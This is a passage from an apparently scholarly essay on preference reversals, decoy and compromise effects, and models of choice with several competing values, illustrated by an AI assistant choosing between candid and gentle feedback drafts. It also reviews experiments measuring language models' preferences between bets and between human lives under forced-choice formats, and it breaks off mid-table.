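If this is right, making the difficult attribute easier to judge should remove the reversal. Hsee tested this with two CD players, one with less sound distortion (0.003 per cent against 0.01) and the other with room for more discs. He told some of the students that distortion in most players ranged from 0.002 to 0.012 per cent. *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1999) gives the average prices.

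| Did students know the range? | Players seen | Better sound, 5 discs | Worse sound, 20 discs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Both | $228 | $204 |
| No | One | $212 | $256 |
| Yes | Both | $222 | $186 |
| Yes | One | $222 | $177 |

The reversal disappeared when the students were given one sentence about the range. That sentence explained what the numbers meant, but it is unlikely to have settled a conflict between sound quality and capacity.

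The effect can look much more like a clash of values. In a study that Hsee and colleagues retell, people imagined a dispute with a neighbour and judged two settlements. One gave them $600 and the neighbour $800, and the other gave each of them $500. When people compared the two, 75 per cent found the first more acceptable, but when they rated the settlements separately, 71 per cent gave the equal split the higher rating. Hsee and colleagues suggest that people cannot easily tell whether $600 is a good settlement until they see another figure, whereas unequal treatment is obvious at once. An observer might instead attribute the change to a conflict between greed and fairness. Money and fairness probably did conflict here, but they did so in both conditions, so the conflict cannot explain why the answers changed.

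Seeing options together does not necessarily lead to better judgments than seeing them separately. However much a difference in distortion between two CD players matters to a buyer in the shop, the buyer may never hear it at home.

Viewing bets separately may also contribute to the classic reversal. *How does preference reversal appear and disappear?* reports that people who judged bets separately preferred the riskier one whether choosing or pricing. But separate viewing is unlikely to be the whole cause, because in Tversky and colleagues' experiment, people saw only one bet when choosing between the riskier bet and the cash, and they still often took less cash than their price for that bet.

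Warmth is probably easier to judge than candour when each of the assistant's drafts is read alone. A reader can hear a friendly tone in a single reply, but may not notice that the reply leaves out the main fault in the plot until they see a franker one beside it. An assistant that scored its drafts one at a time might therefore favour the gentle reply, but send the candid one if it compared the two. Telling it beforehand that the story has ten problems could remove the difference, as giving the range did for the CD players.

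### Four language models choose and price bets

In 2026 an experimenter ran the classic test on Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4-Pro, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-5.5, and published the results in a forum post. The test used 28 pairs of a safer and a riskier bet, some with nearly equal expected values and some with a modest advantage for one bet. Another eight pairs were *dominance checks*, in which one bet was clearly better. For each pair, the experimenter asked which bet the model preferred and, in separate calls, what price it would sell each one for. With three wordings, each model's lowest and highest reasoning settings and ten repetitions, the experiment took 25,920 calls.

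The main measure was the chance that a randomly drawn choice and a randomly drawn pair of prices would rank the two bets differently. If a model chooses the safer bet with probability c and prices it higher with probability v, this chance is

c(1 − v) + (1 − c)v

The first term is the classic reversal and the second is the opposite one. These are the averages for the main wording.

| | Lowest reasoning | Highest reasoning |
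|---|---|---|
| Chose safer bet, priced riskier higher | 38.9% | 25.4% |
| Chose riskier bet, priced safer higher | 9.5% | 5.3% |
| **All inconsistent answers** | **48.4%** | **30.7%** |

The classic kind of reversal was four to five times as common as the other, whereas the two would be equally common if choices and prices favoured the safer bet equally often. This imbalance is more informative than the total of 48.4 per cent, since a model that answered every question at random would score 50. The models rarely failed the dominance checks, so they could compare bets well enough when the more likely prize was not also the smaller one. At the highest reasoning setting, inconsistency fell in all four models, most in Claude and least in GPT-5.5, but remained substantial.

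The experiment therefore shows that these models' choices and prices often disagree, mostly in the same direction as people's, but not that their preferences change. Unequal noise could again explain the disagreement. If a model chose the safer bet 95 per cent of the time and priced it higher 60 per cent of the time, it would score 41 per cent on this measure even though it favoured the same bet in both tasks. To rule out this explanation, a researcher would need to know how often the bet a model usually chose from a pair differed from the one it usually priced higher.

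The cause is also uncertain. Scale compatibility could explain the effect, but a model might just as well calculate expected values when asked for a price and follow a cautious rule when asked to choose. It might also recognise the test, because the effect has been famous for fifty years. The higher reasoning settings changed several things at once. Answers under them were almost ten times as long on average, although Gemini's were slightly shorter and its inconsistency also fell.

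The experimenter registered the plan in advance and balanced the order of the bets, which makes some simpler explanations less likely, but described the paper as unfinished and asked readers to criticise the method. The most useful addition would be the option Tversky and colleagues used in 1990, a fixed sum of cash between the two prices. This could show whether the same models' choices go in a circle or whether, as with most of the people tested in 1990, the price they give the riskier bet doesn't match their choices.

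## When it is reasonable for a choice to depend on the menu

Adding an option can also give someone a good reason to choose differently, even if their values stay the same. In *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993), the economist Amartya Sen argued that nobody can tell whether a set of choices is consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the chooser's objectives, values or norms.

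### Fruit, coffee and frogs' legs

Sen's argument applies even to Chernoff's condition, a modest requirement. If an agent picks X and rejects Y from a small menu, it must not pick Y when options are added. This is close to independence of irrelevant alternatives, but it applies to an agent that always chooses the same way from the same menu. *Choice, internal consistency, and rationality* (Bhattacharyya, Pattanaik and Xu, 2009) discusses several sensible people who break the condition.

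In one of Sen's examples, a party guest prefers apples but thinks it rude to take the last one. He takes a pear when the fruit tray holds several pears and one apple, but he would have taken an apple if there had been two. His taste and his manners conflict only when there is one apple, and he weighs them the same way in both cases.

In Sen's other example, a man invites a woman he met a few hours ago to have coffee with him, and she accepts rather than going home. If he adds that they could also smoke marijuana, she goes home. She learns something about the man from the second offer, and she cares about whom she has coffee with.

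Luce and Raiffa describe a similar case, in which a diner switches from chicken to steak tartare on learning that the restaurant also serves frogs' legs. A single aim, having a good dinner, is enough to explain both choices.

Bhattacharyya and colleagues point out that the guest's and the diner's choices depend on the menu in different ways. The guest's rule is about the menu, because an apple is the last one only in relation to the rest of the tray. The diner's aim does not involve the menu, which he uses only as evidence about the steak.

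Removing options can also make it reasonable to choose differently. Luce and Raiffa imagined an arbitrator who settles a dispute by comparing how far each side falls short of the best it could have got. If one side's best outcomes become impossible, the old settlement may now give that side the best it can still get, while the other side still falls well short. The arbitrator then has a reason to choose a new settlement, although the old one is still available. Wulf Gaertner and Yongsheng Xu describe someone who reads the government's newspaper when there are many papers to choose from, but reads none after the government bans all except its own and one that supports it, because the reader objects to how the menu came about.

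### What a range of products tells a buyer

Shops regularly give customers the kind of evidence that the frogs' legs gave the diner. Suppose a woman wants a rucksack for a weekend's walking. She knows that she carries about as much as most people, but not how many litres that is. If the shop has only a 30-litre and a 40-litre rucksack, she can only guess. If it also has a 50-litre one, 40 litres looks like the ordinary size, so she buys that. If the third rucksack had held 20 litres instead, she would have bought the 30-litre one. Her choice shows a compromise effect, although her needs are the same in each case.

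Wernerfelt (1995), in *A Rational Reconstruction of the Compromise Effect*, proposed that fully rational buyers could follow a rule like this, and argued that people often do. Kamenica (2008), in *Contextual Inference in Markets*, showed that a range of products can still be informative when firms know that buyers learn from it. In Kamenica's model, a firm may try to influence what buyers learn by selling an expensive product of needlessly high quality at a loss, because it makes the other products more attractive.

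The same model explains why people sometimes buy less when they have more options. Overcoming Bias' *Why We Like Middle Options, Small Menus* quotes the reasoning. For example, suppose one flavour of jam suits 50 per cent of buyers, a second suits 30 per cent and a third suits 20 per cent, and shops stock the most popular flavours first. A buyer who has no idea which flavour suits her has a 50 per cent chance of getting the right one if the shop stocks only the first. If she picks at random, her chance falls to 40 per cent with two flavours and 33 per cent with three.

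A menu can even give people a reason to change how much weight they give an attribute. Bertini and Wathieu, in *The Discriminating Consumer*, found that people would pay more for high-quality products and less for low-quality ones when there were many alternatives close together. They suggest that buyers who are unsure how much quality matters take a crowded range as a sign that other buyers care about quality.

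In *The Role of Inference in Context Effects*, Zettelmeyer, Prelec and Wernerfelt (1997) estimated how much of a context effect comes from such inferences. They measured where people thought the available products lay on a scale of price and quality, then used the answers to calculate the effect that inference alone would produce. This predicted effect was two-thirds of the average effect they observed, and it explained about half of the variation between product categories. This share is large, but it comes from one set of products, and inference cannot easily explain the camera result discussed earlier.

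*Learning What to Want* raises the further objection that information should last. If the frogs' legs run out, the diner still knows that the kitchen is good and should still want the steak. Yet researchers can repeatedly produce context effects in people, which suggests that the added option does more than inform them. The objection has less force for a language model that sees each menu in a new conversation. It doesn't remember the larger menu, so it would return to its first choice even if it had switched only because of what it had learned from the larger menu.

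### Why a comparison with a decoy can pay

Howes, Warren and colleagues (2016) argue in *Why Contextual Preference Reversals Maximize Expected Value* that a decoy can be informative to someone who is unsure what the options are worth, even though it is just a worse version of something already on the menu.

Suppose the assistant cannot judge the overall value of any of its drafts. As far as it knows, each is equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 10. The chance that the candid draft is better than the gentle one is then one half. Now suppose it notices that the candid draft is better than a clumsier third one. Of the six possible orders of the three drafts, only these are left, and they are equally likely:

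1. Candid, gentle, clumsier
2. Candid, clumsier, gentle
3. Gentle, candid, clumsier

The candid draft beats the gentle one in two of the three possible orders, so the chance that it is better has risen to two-thirds. Its expected value has risen from 5 to about 6.7, while the gentle draft's is still 5. An assistant that ignored the decoy and tossed a coin between these two drafts would get about 5.8 on average, so it does better to use the comparison with the decoy and choose the candid draft. If the gentle draft were also clearly better than the clumsier one, the order that ranks the gentle draft last would be ruled out, and the chances would be even again.

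In the full model, a person choosing between gambles roughly estimates what each is worth, makes simple comparisons such as which prize is bigger, and picks the gamble with the highest expected value given both. If the estimates are perfect, a decoy never reverses the person's preference. As the estimates get worse, reversals become more common, but the person loses less than someone who relies on the estimates alone. Howes and colleagues fitted the model to an experiment by Douglas Wedell in which people chose, for instance, between an 83 per cent chance of $12 and a 67 per cent chance of $15. On average, the model's rates of preference reversal and decoy choice were within about 1.2 percentage points of the observed rates.

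If Howes and colleagues are right, a decoy should lose its influence when one option is obviously better. An assistant that knew its gentle draft was worth 9 would have no reason to switch after learning that the candid one was probably worth 6.7. Farmer, Warren and colleagues (2016), in *The Effect of Expected Value on Attraction Effect Preference Reversals*, found that decoys still worked when the choice had consequences, but not when the difference in expected value was large. This is only weak support for the model, because most other explanations also imply that close choices are the easiest to change.

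The model fits the evidence on phantom decoys less well. It predicts that a phantom decoy, which is an unavailable option, will make people less likely to choose the available option it beats. A study of gambles found this, but experiments with consumer products more often found the opposite.

A bigger problem with applying the argument to decoy experiments is that the calculation above assumes the clumsier draft might have turned out better than the candid one. If a researcher makes the clumsier draft by spoiling the candid one, the candid draft is bound to win the comparison, however good or bad it is, so the chance that it is better than the gentle draft is still one half. People who choose the target in such an experiment may be following a habit that serves them well elsewhere, but the decoy hasn't given them a reason to choose it. A shop can exploit the same habit by adding a decoy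 to sell a particular product.

### Redescribing the options

The standard reply to Sen keeps the consistency conditions and redescribes the options. Taking the last apple then counts as a different option from taking one of two apples. The guest ranks an apple from a pair first, a pear second and the last apple third, and he follows that ranking with both trays. Likewise, the diner first chose between chicken and a steak tartare of doubtful quality, and then between chicken and a tartare that was probably good.

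The philosopher John Broome pointed out the danger in this. His character Maurice would rather stay at home than visit Rome, would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, and would rather go mountaineering than stay at home. These preferences are circular unless staying at home when he could have gone to Rome is a different option from staying at home when he could have gone mountaineering. He can then rank the first above Rome, Rome above mountaineering, and mountaineering above the second. But anyone's circular preferences can be redescribed in this way. Bhattacharyya and colleagues show that if every option's description includes the whole menu, no option ever appears on two menus. No pattern of choices can then break the conditions, so even an assistant that picked its drafts by tossing a coin would count as consistent.

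Broome treats two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Taking the last apple counts as different from taking one of several, because it is rational to want to avoid being rude. Maurice's two ways of staying at home count as different if, for example, it is reasonable for him to think that turning down the mountains would be cowardly. Picking a draft from the top of a list and picking the same draft from the bottom count as the same outcome, since the user gets the same words either way.

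This limit makes consistency depend on a judgment about which preferences are rational. That is hard to accept for anyone who thinks reason requires people's preferences to be consistent but does not determine what they should want. Many followers of David Hume hold this view, and *Rational preferences and reindividuation of relevant alternatives in decision theory* (2017) defends a moderate version of it. It argues that decision theory assumes the options already include everything that matters to the agent, so the theory cannot determine whether a description is legitimate. Filipović, in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, reviews the main attempts to limit redescription and concludes that they leave the requirements of rationality either too permissive or unjustified. He would rather give up fine distinctions between outcomes and accept that these requirements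 do not hold everywhere.

Bhattacharyya and colleagues use a less demanding limit. They treat two choices of the same thing as different only if they differ in a feature that matters to the agent's own criteria. The guest's rule is about single fruits, so the number of apples matters but the colour of the tray does not. They think redescribing the options leaves Sen's argument intact, because an observer must know the rule before using it to redescribe them. When an agent's choices break a consistency condition, either the agent is incoherent or the observer has left out something the agent cares about, and the observer cannot tell which from the choices alone. Zeng and Zahn (2015) likewise note in *Contextuality and the Weak Axiom in the Theory of Choice* that redefining the options requires background knowledge that an analyst may not have.

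Broome's stricter limit is easier to apply to an AI assistant than to a stranger at a party, because the assistant's developer has to decide anyway which differences the assistant should care about.

### What a third draft can tell the assistant

Suppose the user pastes in some draft replies and asks the assistant to choose one for the story. The assistant's only aim is to give this user the most useful reply, but it doesn't know whether the user needs criticism or encouragement.

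| Reply | Worth if the user needs criticism | Worth if the user needs encouragement | Expected worth at 50:50 | Expected worth at 80:20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 9 | 2 | 5.5 | 7.6 |
| Gentle | 4 | 8 | 6 | 4.8 |
| Clumsier candid | 8 | 1 | 4.5 | 6.6 |

With only the first two drafts, the assistant assigns equal probability to the two needs and picks the gentle reply. Then the user adds the clumsier candid draft. Suppose 40 per cent of users who need criticism would add a second candid draft, but only 10 per cent of the others would. The chance that this user needs criticism rises to 0.5 × 0.4 / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.1), or 80 per cent, and the assistant switches to the candid reply.

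The switch is reasonable even by Broome's standard, because a frank reply is better when the person probably needs one than when they may not. To an observer, however, it would look just like a change of values. The table uses the honesty and kindness scores from earlier, and an assistant that raised its weight for honesty from 0.5 to 0.8 would get the same totals.

The assistant can't justify the switch in this way if it wrote all three drafts itself, because the third then gives it no new information about the user. The same is true if a researcher added the third draft at random and told the assistant so. Valkanova and Yordanov's hiring prompts already stated how much each qualification mattered, so the extra candidate gave the models no good reason to switch either.

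Training the assistant to ignore every added draft would remove these unjustified switches, but it would also make the assistant worse at noticing what its users need.

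## Why competing values can be fitted to almost any inconsistent choices

An observer can make any set of choices look consistent by redescribing the options, or by leaving the options as they are and attributing more values to the agent. Suppose the assistant sends the gentle draft when it has two drafts to choose from, and the candid one when it has more. The observer can say that kindness decided the first choice and honesty the second. That may be true, but the observer could have given a similar explanation whatever the assistant had chosen.

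### A ranking for every menu

Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler (2002) made this problem precise in *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales*. They consider an agent that picks exactly one option from every possible menu. A set of rankings explains the agent's choices if, for every menu, at least one of the rankings places the chosen option above the others on that menu. Nothing restricts which ranking applies to which menu, so every pattern of choice has such an explanation, because each menu could have its own ranking.

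An observer never needs that many. One ranking per option is enough, with that option at the top, since the observer can use it whenever the agent picks the option. Kalai and colleagues show how to save one more, so that N options never require more than N − 1 rankings. Suppose the assistant picks the candid draft from a menu of three. The method starts with a draft that it did not pick from the full menu, such as the gentle one, and puts that draft second in every ranking:

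1. Candid, gentle, clumsier candid
2. Clumsier candid, gentle, candid

If the assistant picks either candid draft from any menu, the ranking with that draft at the top explains the choice. If it picks the gentle draft, at least one of the other drafts must be missing from the menu. The gentle draft is then the best available option in the ranking that puts the missing draft first.

A developer can offer the assistant three drafts in three different pairs and all at once, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 24 possible patterns of choice. A single ranking can explain only six of them, but two rankings can explain any of the 18 inconsistent ones. A test with only three drafts therefore cannot refute the claim that the assistant has two competing values, even if it chooses at random.

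Explaining choices among more options usually takes more rankings. As the number of options, N, grows, the share of choice patterns that can be explained with fewer than N − 1 rankings shrinks towards zero, and whenever N is above 19, at least one pattern requires all N − 1. Kalai and colleagues therefore judge an explanation by the smallest number of rankings that works. The larger this number, the less meaningful the explanation. If an observer needs 29 rankings to explain choices among 30 options, the rankings do little more than restate the recorded choices.

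It can be very hard to find the smallest number of values, each treated as a ranking of the options, that explains a record of choices. Apesteguia and Ballester (2007), in *On the Complexity of Rationalizing Behavior*, prove that the general problem is NP-complete when the record covers only some of the possible menus. It is easy to check whether a proposed set of rankings fits such a record, but a fast general method for finding the smallest set could also be used to solve many other problems that have no known fast solution. An observer who has explained a long record with six values may therefore have no practical way to find out whether three would have been enough.

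### Why the number of rankings is not the number of values

Kalai and colleagues also work out how many rankings various rules of choice require. These are the numbers for 100 options.

| Rule | Rankings needed |
|---|---|
| Pick the most moral option if it is moral enough, and otherwise the most selfish one | 1 |
| Pick the second-best option | 7 |
| Pick the best candidate from whichever of ten fields has the most candidates | 10 |
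| Pick the middle candidate on a scale from left to right | Between 41 and 91 |

An agent that follows the moral rule has two values that often conflict, but its choices fit a single ranking. That ranking puts the sufficiently moral options first, in order of morality, and then the rest, in order of self-interest. The recruiter who picks from the largest field has only one underlying ranking of candidates, but explaining the recruiter's choices takes ten.

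It takes the most rankings to explain the choices of a voter who picks the middle candidate, although Kalai and colleagues suggest that two fixed, opposed considerations may explain them better. Their method cannot represent balancing two considerations, because it lets only one ranking decide each menu. For the same reason, an assistant that always looked for a middle course between honesty and kindness could appear to have dozens of values.

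An extra ranking need not represent a value. If a diner's order depends on whether frogs' legs are on the menu, his choices take two rankings to explain, although his only aim is a good dinner. Kalai and colleagues note that this explanation appeals partly because it uses few rankings and partly because it is easy to say when each one applies.

### Combining the values by a fixed rule

A model that gives every value, or "self", some influence on every choice and combines them all by one fixed rule is stricter than one that lets a different value decide each menu. But Ambrus and Rozen (2015) show in *Rationalising Choice with Multi-self Models* that even if the researcher specifies the rule completely, the stricter model typically has no testable implications unless the researcher also limits the number of selves.

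The working-paper version, *Rationalizing Choice with Multi-Self Models* (Ambrus and Rozen, 2008), measures how far an agent's choices depart from consistency. It shows that, under one further assumption about the rule, explaining those choices generally takes at most five selves, or "reasons", for every "mistake". A developer who adds a value whenever the assistant does something odd can therefore expect the model to fit eventually.

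The bargaining model of de Clippel and Eliaz fixes the rule and also limits the number of values to two. The bargaining described earlier amounts to giving each option a score on each value, with one point for every option on the menu that ranks below it on that value. The agent picks the option whose lower score is highest. In the running example, the candid draft ranks first on honesty, the clumsier candid one second and the gentle one last. On kindness, the gentle draft ranks first, then the candid one, then the clumsier one. The table also includes the blunt draft, which is the most honest and the least kind.

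| Menu | Draft | Honesty score | Kindness score | Worse score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two drafts | Candid | 1 | 0 | **0** |
| | Gentle | 0 | 1 | **0** |
| With the clumsier draft | Candid | 2 | 1 | **1** |
| | Gentle | 0 | 2 | **0** |
| | Clumsier candid | 1 | 0 | **0** |
| With the blunt draft | Candid | 1 | 1 | **1** |
| | Gentle | 0 | 2 | **0** |
| | Blunt | 2 | 0 | **0** |

The scores tie when there are only two drafts, so the assistant may well send the gentle one. Adding the clumsier draft makes the candid one the only winner, which is a decoy effect. Adding the blunt draft instead produces the compromise effect described earlier.

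Honesty and kindness conflict in the same way on all three menus, so the reversal doesn't show that the conflict grew or that a new value appeared.

The rule for combining the values matters as much as the values themselves. Two other rules that de Clippel and Eliaz consider also produce a tie between the original drafts but treat the larger menus differently.

| Rule | With the clumsier draft | With the blunt draft |
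|---|---|---|
| Pick the draft with the highest worse score | Candid wins | Candid wins |
| Pick the draft with the highest total score | Candid wins | All three tie |
| Discard any draft that another beats on both values, then pick the highest worse score | Candid and gentle tie | Candid wins |

The drafts' rankings on honesty and on kindness are the same under every rule. Yet one assistant shows both context effects, another only the decoy effect, and a third only the compromise effect. A developer who found that two assistants responded differently to a decoy would be wrong to infer from this that their values differed.

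This model allows only two values and one rule, so evidence can count against it. The original drafts tie whenever the two values rank them differently. If the assistant sent the gentle draft from the pair every time, the model would imply that both values ranked it higher, and the assistant could then never send the candid draft from a menu that also contained the gentle one. The reversal of a firm preference would therefore refute the model, though the reversal of a preference closer to an even split might not.

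Under De Clippel and Eliaz's rule, some pair of rankings can explain an agent's choices exactly when those choices meet eight conditions. One condition is that if every pair among three options ties, the agent must pick a single option from all three. Even when the choices meet all eight conditions, the observer has to decide which ranking to call honesty and which to call kindness, because swapping the two rankings does not change the choices they explain.

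### One value and limited attention

The inattentive assistant described earlier could make similar choices with only one value. Limited-attention models describe such an agent, which always ranks the options the same way but picks the best of only those it notices. In 2012, Yusufcan Masatlioglu, Daisuke Nakajima and Erkut Ozbay gave conditions under which an observer can still infer something about the agent's ranking from its choices.

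The model in *Associative Networks in Decision Making* adds links between options, so that noticing one can lead the agent to consider another. Suppose the assistant cares only about honesty. It independently notices the candid draft 40 per cent of the time, the gentle one 90 per cent and the clumsier one 50 per cent. If it notices either the candid draft or the clumsier one, it considers both.

| Menu | Sends candid | Sends gentle | Sends clumsier | Sends nothing |
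|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two drafts | 40% | 54% | – | 6% |
| With the clumsier draft | 70% | 27% | 0% | 3% |

The clumsier draft raises the candid one's share by 30 points, which breaks regularity and puts the candid draft ahead of the gentle one.

An observer who is free to add links after seeing the choices can explain a good deal, much as one who is free to add values can. If noticing an extreme option leads the agent to consider the middle one, but not vice versa, the model can produce a compromise effect. If noticing an inferior option leads the agent to consider a competitor, it can produce a repulsion effect.

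An experimenter can, however, test for a link directly with a phantom decoy. Suppose the assistant can send only the candid draft or nothing, and the experimenter also shows it the clumsier draft, marked as unavailable. If the link exists, the figures above imply that the assistant would send the candid draft 70 per cent of the time instead of 40. If showing the clumsier draft made no difference, the link could not explain the decoy effect.

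Some attention models also include competing values. *Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes*, a paper from October 2026, gives each attribute its own ranking and its own level of attention. Under its additive rule, the last option in a ranking gets one point, the next gets two, and so on. The probability of choosing an option is

P = average over the attributes of (attention × option's points ÷ total points in the ranking)

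The remaining probability is the chance that the agent chooses nothing. If honesty has an attention level of 0.6 and kindness has 0.9, the assistant chooses as follows.

| Menu | Candid | Gentle | Third draft | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two drafts | 35% | 40% | – | 25% |
| With the clumsier draft | 30% | 27.5% | 17.5% | 25% |
| With the blunt draft | 25% | 27.5% | 22.5% | 25% |

Adding the clumsier draft puts the candid draft ahead of the gentle one whenever honesty gets less attention than kindness but more than half as much. The rankings and attention levels are the same on both menus, so this reversal doesn't reflect a change in values either.

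However, adding the blunt draft can never make the candid one the most popular. The candid draft beats the blunt one only if kindness gets more attention than honesty, and beats the gentle one only if honesty gets more attention than kindness, so it can't beat both at once. The rule therefore allows decoy effects but rules out compromise effects, which people often show.

The additive rule reproduces only part of the decoy effect. The candid draft overtakes the gentle one, but its share falls from 35 to 30 per cent. Under this rule, adding a decoy to a pair always lowers the target's share, whatever the attention levels, so it cannot explain the olive oil experiment, in which a decoy greatly increased the share of shoppers who chose the target.

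### What deferred choices say about conflict

Value conflict may still sometimes affect a choice, rather than only being used to explain it afterwards. Amos Tversky and Eldar Shafir found in 1992 that hard trade-offs make people more likely to put off a decision, and Ravi Dhar reported related evidence in 1997 for choices where no option had a decisive advantage. An assistant that put off its choice might ask the user what kind of feedback would help before sending either draft.

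The October 2026 paper also has a multiplicative rule, which can produce this behaviour. For each attribute, the rule gives the top option a score equal to that attribute's level of attention and divides the remainder (one minus the attention) equally among the other options. An option's probability is the product of its scores on all the attributes, so it does well only if it comes top on most of them. If there is only one option, it is top on every attribute. With the same attention levels as before, the rule gives these results.

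| Menu | Sends candid | Sends the other draft | Defers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candid only | 54% | – | 46% |
| Candid and clumsier candid | 54% | 4% | 42% |
| Candid and gentle | 6% | 36% | 58% |

Adding the clumsier draft makes the assistant slightly less likely to defer, because the candid draft is still best on both values. Adding the gentle draft makes it more likely to defer, because each draft is best on only one value.

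The honest but inattentive assistant would send nothing 60 per cent of the time if offered only the candid draft, because it would often fail to notice it. Adding the gentle draft would cut that figure to 6 per cent. In this model, adding an option can only make the assistant more likely to find something to choose. If deferral rises when the gentle draft is added but not when the clumsier one is, that is good evidence of conflict, and simple inattention can't explain it.

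A high rate of deferral is much weaker evidence of conflict on its own. In one of the paper's examples, five attributes all rank the same option first, so there is no conflict, and each gets an attention level of 0.85 or 0.9. The multiplicative rule still has the agent choose nothing 53 per cent of the time, because the agent has so many attributes to consider.

An observer also can't tell from deferral why a choice reversed. An assistant might hesitate because honesty and kindness conflict, then send the candid draft because a decoy drew its attention to that draft.

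### Conflict models that can fail

A conflict explanation is testable only if it rules out some choices beforehand. One way to do this is to fix the values and their rankings in advance. The candid draft ranks above its clumsier version on both honesty and kindness, so neither value can explain why an assistant would pick the clumsier one over it. Even if either value may decide any menu, these two rankings can explain only eight of the 24 possible patterns of choice among the three drafts. An observer who can make up two rankings afterwards can explain any of the 24. Limiting the number of rankings without fixing them restricts the explanation only when there are more options. A model can also include a separate term for presentation, so that competing values don't have to explain everything.

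Another way is to fix the order in which the values apply. Apesteguia and Ballester describe the *rational shortlist method*, which Paola Manzini and Marco Mariotti proposed in 2007. The agent eliminates options by one criterion and then chooses among the rest by another, applying the criteria in the same order on every menu.

Suppose the assistant first eliminates any draft that is at least 6 points less honest than another, then sends the kindest draft left. With the original pair, the gentle draft is only 5 points less honest than the candid one, so the assistant keeps it and sends it because it is kinder. The blunt draft is 6 points more honest than the gentle one, so when it is added, the assistant eliminates the gentle draft and sends the candid one, which is kinder than the blunt one. The choice has reversed, although both criteria and their order stayed the same.

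Adding the clumsier draft instead changes nothing, because the gentle draft is within 6 points of both candid ones and is still the kindest. Shortlists based on other criteria could produce a decoy effect, in which the assistant switches from the gentle draft to the candid one, but only if it would choose the clumsier draft over the gentle one in a direct comparison. If the gentle draft beats each of the others in a pair, neither can eliminate it, and it also beats whichever of them survives, so the assistant must pick it from all three. A developer could check this with one more question, asking the assistant to choose between the gentle and clumsier drafts.

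A model can even allow any number of selves and still be testable, if it restricts how they combine. Aguiar, Hjertstrand and colleagues (2020), in *A Rationalization of the Weak Axiom of Revealed Preference*, study shoppers whose selves form coalitions, as in some kinds of majority vote. Their restriction rules out direct reversals between two bundles of goods but allows longer cycles. For example, a shopper might spend 22 on bundle A when B costs 13 and C costs 25, spend 22 on B when C costs 13 and A costs 25, and spend 22 on C when A costs 13 and B costs 25. If the shopper could never afford the bundle that cost 25, no choice between two bundles was reversed. But the shopper chose A over B, B over C, and C over A, so no single ranking can explain the choices.

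Aguiar and colleagues cite several studies in which people's purchases broke the stricter condition, forbidding cycles of any length, more often than the one forbidding only direct reversals. Even if these findings favour their kind of conflict model, the model could not explain the assistant's choices with the same restriction applied to its drafts. The assistant sent the gentle draft from the pair and the candid one from the larger menu, which is a direct reversal between two options.

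## How forced choice and option order distort measured values of language models

Tests of language models' values often use a *forced choice*, in which the model must pick one of two options, usually by replying with a single letter, and cannot answer "neither" or "no preference". The lack of a neutral answer and the order of the options can both affect the result.

### What a no-choice option does to people's choices

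Ravi Dhar and Itamar Simonson compared forced and free choices in *The Effect of Forced Choice on Choice* (2003). When people could decline to choose, the compromise effect became weaker and the decoy effect became stronger. Dhar and Simonson argue that people who can't decide often settle for a middle option when forced to choose, but many of them decline when they can. The option a decoy is meant to promote loses fewer supporters, because it is clearly better than the decoy, which gives people a reason to pick it.

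Suppose the assistant has to send one of three drafts. In 100 cases, it sends the blunt one 15 times, the candid one 50 times and the gentle one 35 times. In 20 of those 50 cases, it picks the candid draft only because it is in the middle. If the assistant could ask the user a question instead, it would do so in those 20 cases. The gentle draft would then lead the candid one 35 to 30, even though the assistant values each draft as much as before.

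*Rejectable Choice Sets* argues that a no-choice option can change what people choose even if nobody selects it. So if a researcher adds a "no preference" answer and nobody picks it, it may still have affected which of the other answers people chose.

### From "A" or "B" to an exchange rate between lives

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, used forced choice to look for value systems in language models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, from receiving a kayak to an asteroid hitting the Earth, and showed them in pairs to 23 models. The prompt asked which "implied state of the world" the model would prefer and told it to respond with only "A" or "B". In most experiments they asked each question ten times. They also swapped the two outcomes and pooled the answers from both orders, so a model that always answered "A" counted as choosing each outcome half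 the time.

They then fitted a *Thurstone model*, which is a random utility model with normally distributed noise. Each outcome x has an average value μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and the probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The formula gives 50 per cent when the two averages are equal, and 84 per cent when μ(x) is higher than the other average by the square root in the formula.

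The formula predicted larger models' choices better than smaller models' choices. Preference cycles fell below 1 per cent in the largest models. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that coherent value systems emerge as models grow.

Their most disputed result concerns human lives. They offered outcomes in which different numbers of people from different countries were saved from terminal illness, and fitted a curve for each country:

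U(N) = a × ln(N) + b

The exchange rate between two countries is the ratio of the numbers of lives at which their curves give the same utility. Mazeika and colleagues reported an exchange rate of about ten American lives to one Japanese life for GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024.

An exchange rate can make a weak preference look strong. If two countries' curves have the same slope a, and their values of b differ by d, the rate is e^(d/a). In these invented cases, the noise for each outcome has a standard deviation of 1.

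| Slope a | Gap d | Exchange rate | Choice of the favoured country at equal numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.15 | 10 to 1 | 79% |
| 0.1 | 0.23 | 10 to 1 | 56% |

The second model barely responds to the number of lives at stake, so choosing one option only slightly more than half the time is enough to produce a rate of ten to one. Readers need the choice probabilities as well as the rate to tell which kind of model produced it.

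### What GPT-4o did when it could decline

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, suspected that the hierarchy of countries came from the missing neutral answer. They asked GPT-4o to compare lives from every pair of the same eleven countries, in both directions and three times over. They did this with a five-point scale that had "No preference" in the middle and with a four-point scale that had no midpoint. GPT-4o chose "No preference" for every pair on the five-point scale, but favoured some countries over others on the four-point scale.

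Khan and colleagues averaged ratings on a scale, whereas the original study by Mazeika and colleagues fitted utilities to choices between two lettered options and derived exchange rates from them. So the new experiment reproduced the general finding that GPT-4o ranks countries when it has to, but it did not test the ratio of ten to one.

Khan and colleagues also examined how other format changes affect models' apparent cultural values. They tested five leading models of the time on pairs of job application letters that GPT-4o had rewritten to express opposite sides of six cultural contrasts, such as individualism versus collectivism.

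| Change of format | Contrasts with a significant shift |
|---|---|
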